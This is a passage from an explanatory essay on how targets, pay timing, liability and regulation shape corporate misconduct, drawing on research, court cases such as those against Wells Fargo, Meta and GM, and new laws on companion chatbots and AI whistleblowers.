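Good evidence shows that targets can produce misconduct. In a 2004 experiment, Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had people make words from sets of letters and report how many they had found. People with a specific goal overstated their results more often than people told to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal. The American bank Wells Fargo pressed branch staff to sell each customer several products, and in 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over several years while keeping the sales goals.

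Wells Fargo dropped the goals that October, and customers opened over 40% fewer current accounts that month than a year earlier. Part of the fall was presumably in accounts nobody had wanted. But front-page coverage of the scandal would also have put off real customers, so we can't tell from the fall how much misconduct the goals had caused.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and because each factory chose and paid its own auditor, the auditors had a reason to report favourable results. In a randomised trial, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had some of their readings checked. Without any ethics training, the auditors became about 80%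 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

An analyst who measures distress among a companion app's users, and whose manager needs the launch to go ahead, is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors. A company could move such analysts out of the product team, pay them from a separate budget and have someone else repeat a sample of their work. The comparison is limited because the Gujarat regulator wanted accurate readings, and a company's executives may not.

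The timing of a reward also affects how well it works. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) had Indian bank loan officers assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay depended on how the loans turned out examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions, but the effect weakened when the reward came months later. For an AI product, a rise in daily users shows up within a week, while users' dependence may take a year to become visible. A company that pays bonuses for growth now and counts the harm later should expect the harm to have less influence on engineers' decisions.

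### Verdicts, settlements and state suits

Legal liability can penalize a company financially, much as a deduction from a bonus penalizes an employee. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become hooked on their apps as a child. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers challenged the design of the apps, including features that keep people scrolling. Meta is appealing. In New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety, a jury returned a $375 million verdict. The state's consumer law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so that penalty implies at least 75,000 violations.

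Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, or roughly $6 million every 20 minutes and $375 million every 20 hours. The Los Angeles case matters more as a guide to the thousands of similar claims that lawyers have filed. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion, or nearly a month of Meta's revenue. Most plaintiffs won't win that much, and an appeals court could remove the legal basis for all the claims.

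In August 2026, Meta settled with states that had sued it. For a product team, a settlement's conditions can matter more than its price, because a company can absorb a payment without changing any features. For example, a condition that kept night-time notifications to teenagers turned off would take that decision away from the growth staff, if someone outside the company could check compliance.

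In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, so state enforcement now reaches chatbots as well as feeds. These suits are at an early stage. A chatbot company is in some ways more exposed to liability than a social network, because its own product generates the harmful words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the maker of Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated the app as a product for her design claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the design had caused his death.

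Verdicts affect the people who made the design decisions only indirectly. The engineers who designed a feature that a child used in 2015 may have collected their bonuses and left long before a jury hears the case in 2026. Shareholders pay the damages, and current staff work under whatever new rules the lawyers write. Liability can therefore change a company's policy without giving any particular product manager a reason to be careful, unless the company includes the expected loss in the team's targets.

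### Laws on companion chatbots and whistleblowers

Legislators have begun to set requirements that apply before anyone is hurt. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

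A three-hour reminder would do little to prevent the good-night message. The companion app could comply with both laws and still tell a tired adult that the app will be lonely. The laws can make companies pay for some omissions, such as having no plan for a user in crisis, but let them choose their own engagement metrics.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But a catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, through such things as weapons or cyberattacks. A chatbot that makes many people dependent doesn't qualify, because the harm is spread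 across separate users, and a growth engineer who notices it isn't among the protected staff. That engineer may have better protection under California's older employment law, which covers reports of any suspected violation of law. The companion chatbot law helps a little here, because it makes illegal some conduct that engineers could previously object to only on ethical grounds.

### Looking for harm or keeping it off the record

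A company that fears lawsuits can look for harm and fix it, or it can avoid producing evidence that it knew about the harm. Suppose managers suspect that a feature worth $3 million hurts some users, and they estimate a 10% chance of losing in court if they ship it. A jury might award $10 million if the company didn't know about the harm, but $40 million if the company's own study had shown a risk.

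| What the company does | Gain from the feature | Expected damages | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ships without studying it | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Studies it and ships anyway | $3 million | $4 million | −$1 million |
| Studies it and ships a safer, less engaging version | $1.5 million | close to nothing | about $1.5 million |

On these figures, shipping without a study is the most profitable choice. If juries punished a company just as heavily for failing to investigate, that choice would lose $1 million on average, and the safer version would be the most profitable. Negligence law covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, but plaintiffs can prove knowledge with a memo much more easily than they can prove what a missing study would have found.

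Companies have tried to keep damaging words out of their records. In 2008, General Motors (GM) gave employees a presentation that listed 69 words and phrases to avoid when writing about safety, including "defect" and "deathtrap". American regulators published the list in 2014, after GM had failed for years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. An engineer who must write "does not perform to design" may find it easier to forget that someone could die, so a precaution against lawsuits can also encourage ethical fading. Google deleted staff chats by default after 24 hours, and in 2024 the federal judge in its search monopoly case criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

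In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted any findings.

GM also responded in the opposite way. After the ignition switch scandal brought penalties, lawsuits and hearings in Congress, the company hired more safety investigators, asked employees to report problems, and recalled about 30 million vehicles in 2014, many for faults unrelated to ignition switches. GM already knew about some of these faults or could have found them earlier, but it looked for them only once concealment had become the more expensive choice. This evidence comes from one company in one extraordinary year, and the publicity may have mattered as much as the legal threat.

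Medicine has better data on how the threat of a lawsuit affects professionals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used the fact that American soldiers on active duty can't sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their relatives can. Doctors treated patients who could sue about 5% more intensively, with no measurable improvement in the patients' health. AI companies could respond to lawsuits similarly, by adding warnings and reviews that look good in court but do little for users.

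Institutions can protect honest records. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, though the study had no comparison group and claims may have been falling elsewhere.

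Both schemes deal with mistakes that people wish they hadn't made. An AI company could reasonably get similar protection for a study that finds a feature causes unexpected harm, as long as the protection lapses if the company leaves the feature unchanged. California's companion chatbot law instead requires operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, so they can no longer choose not to count them.
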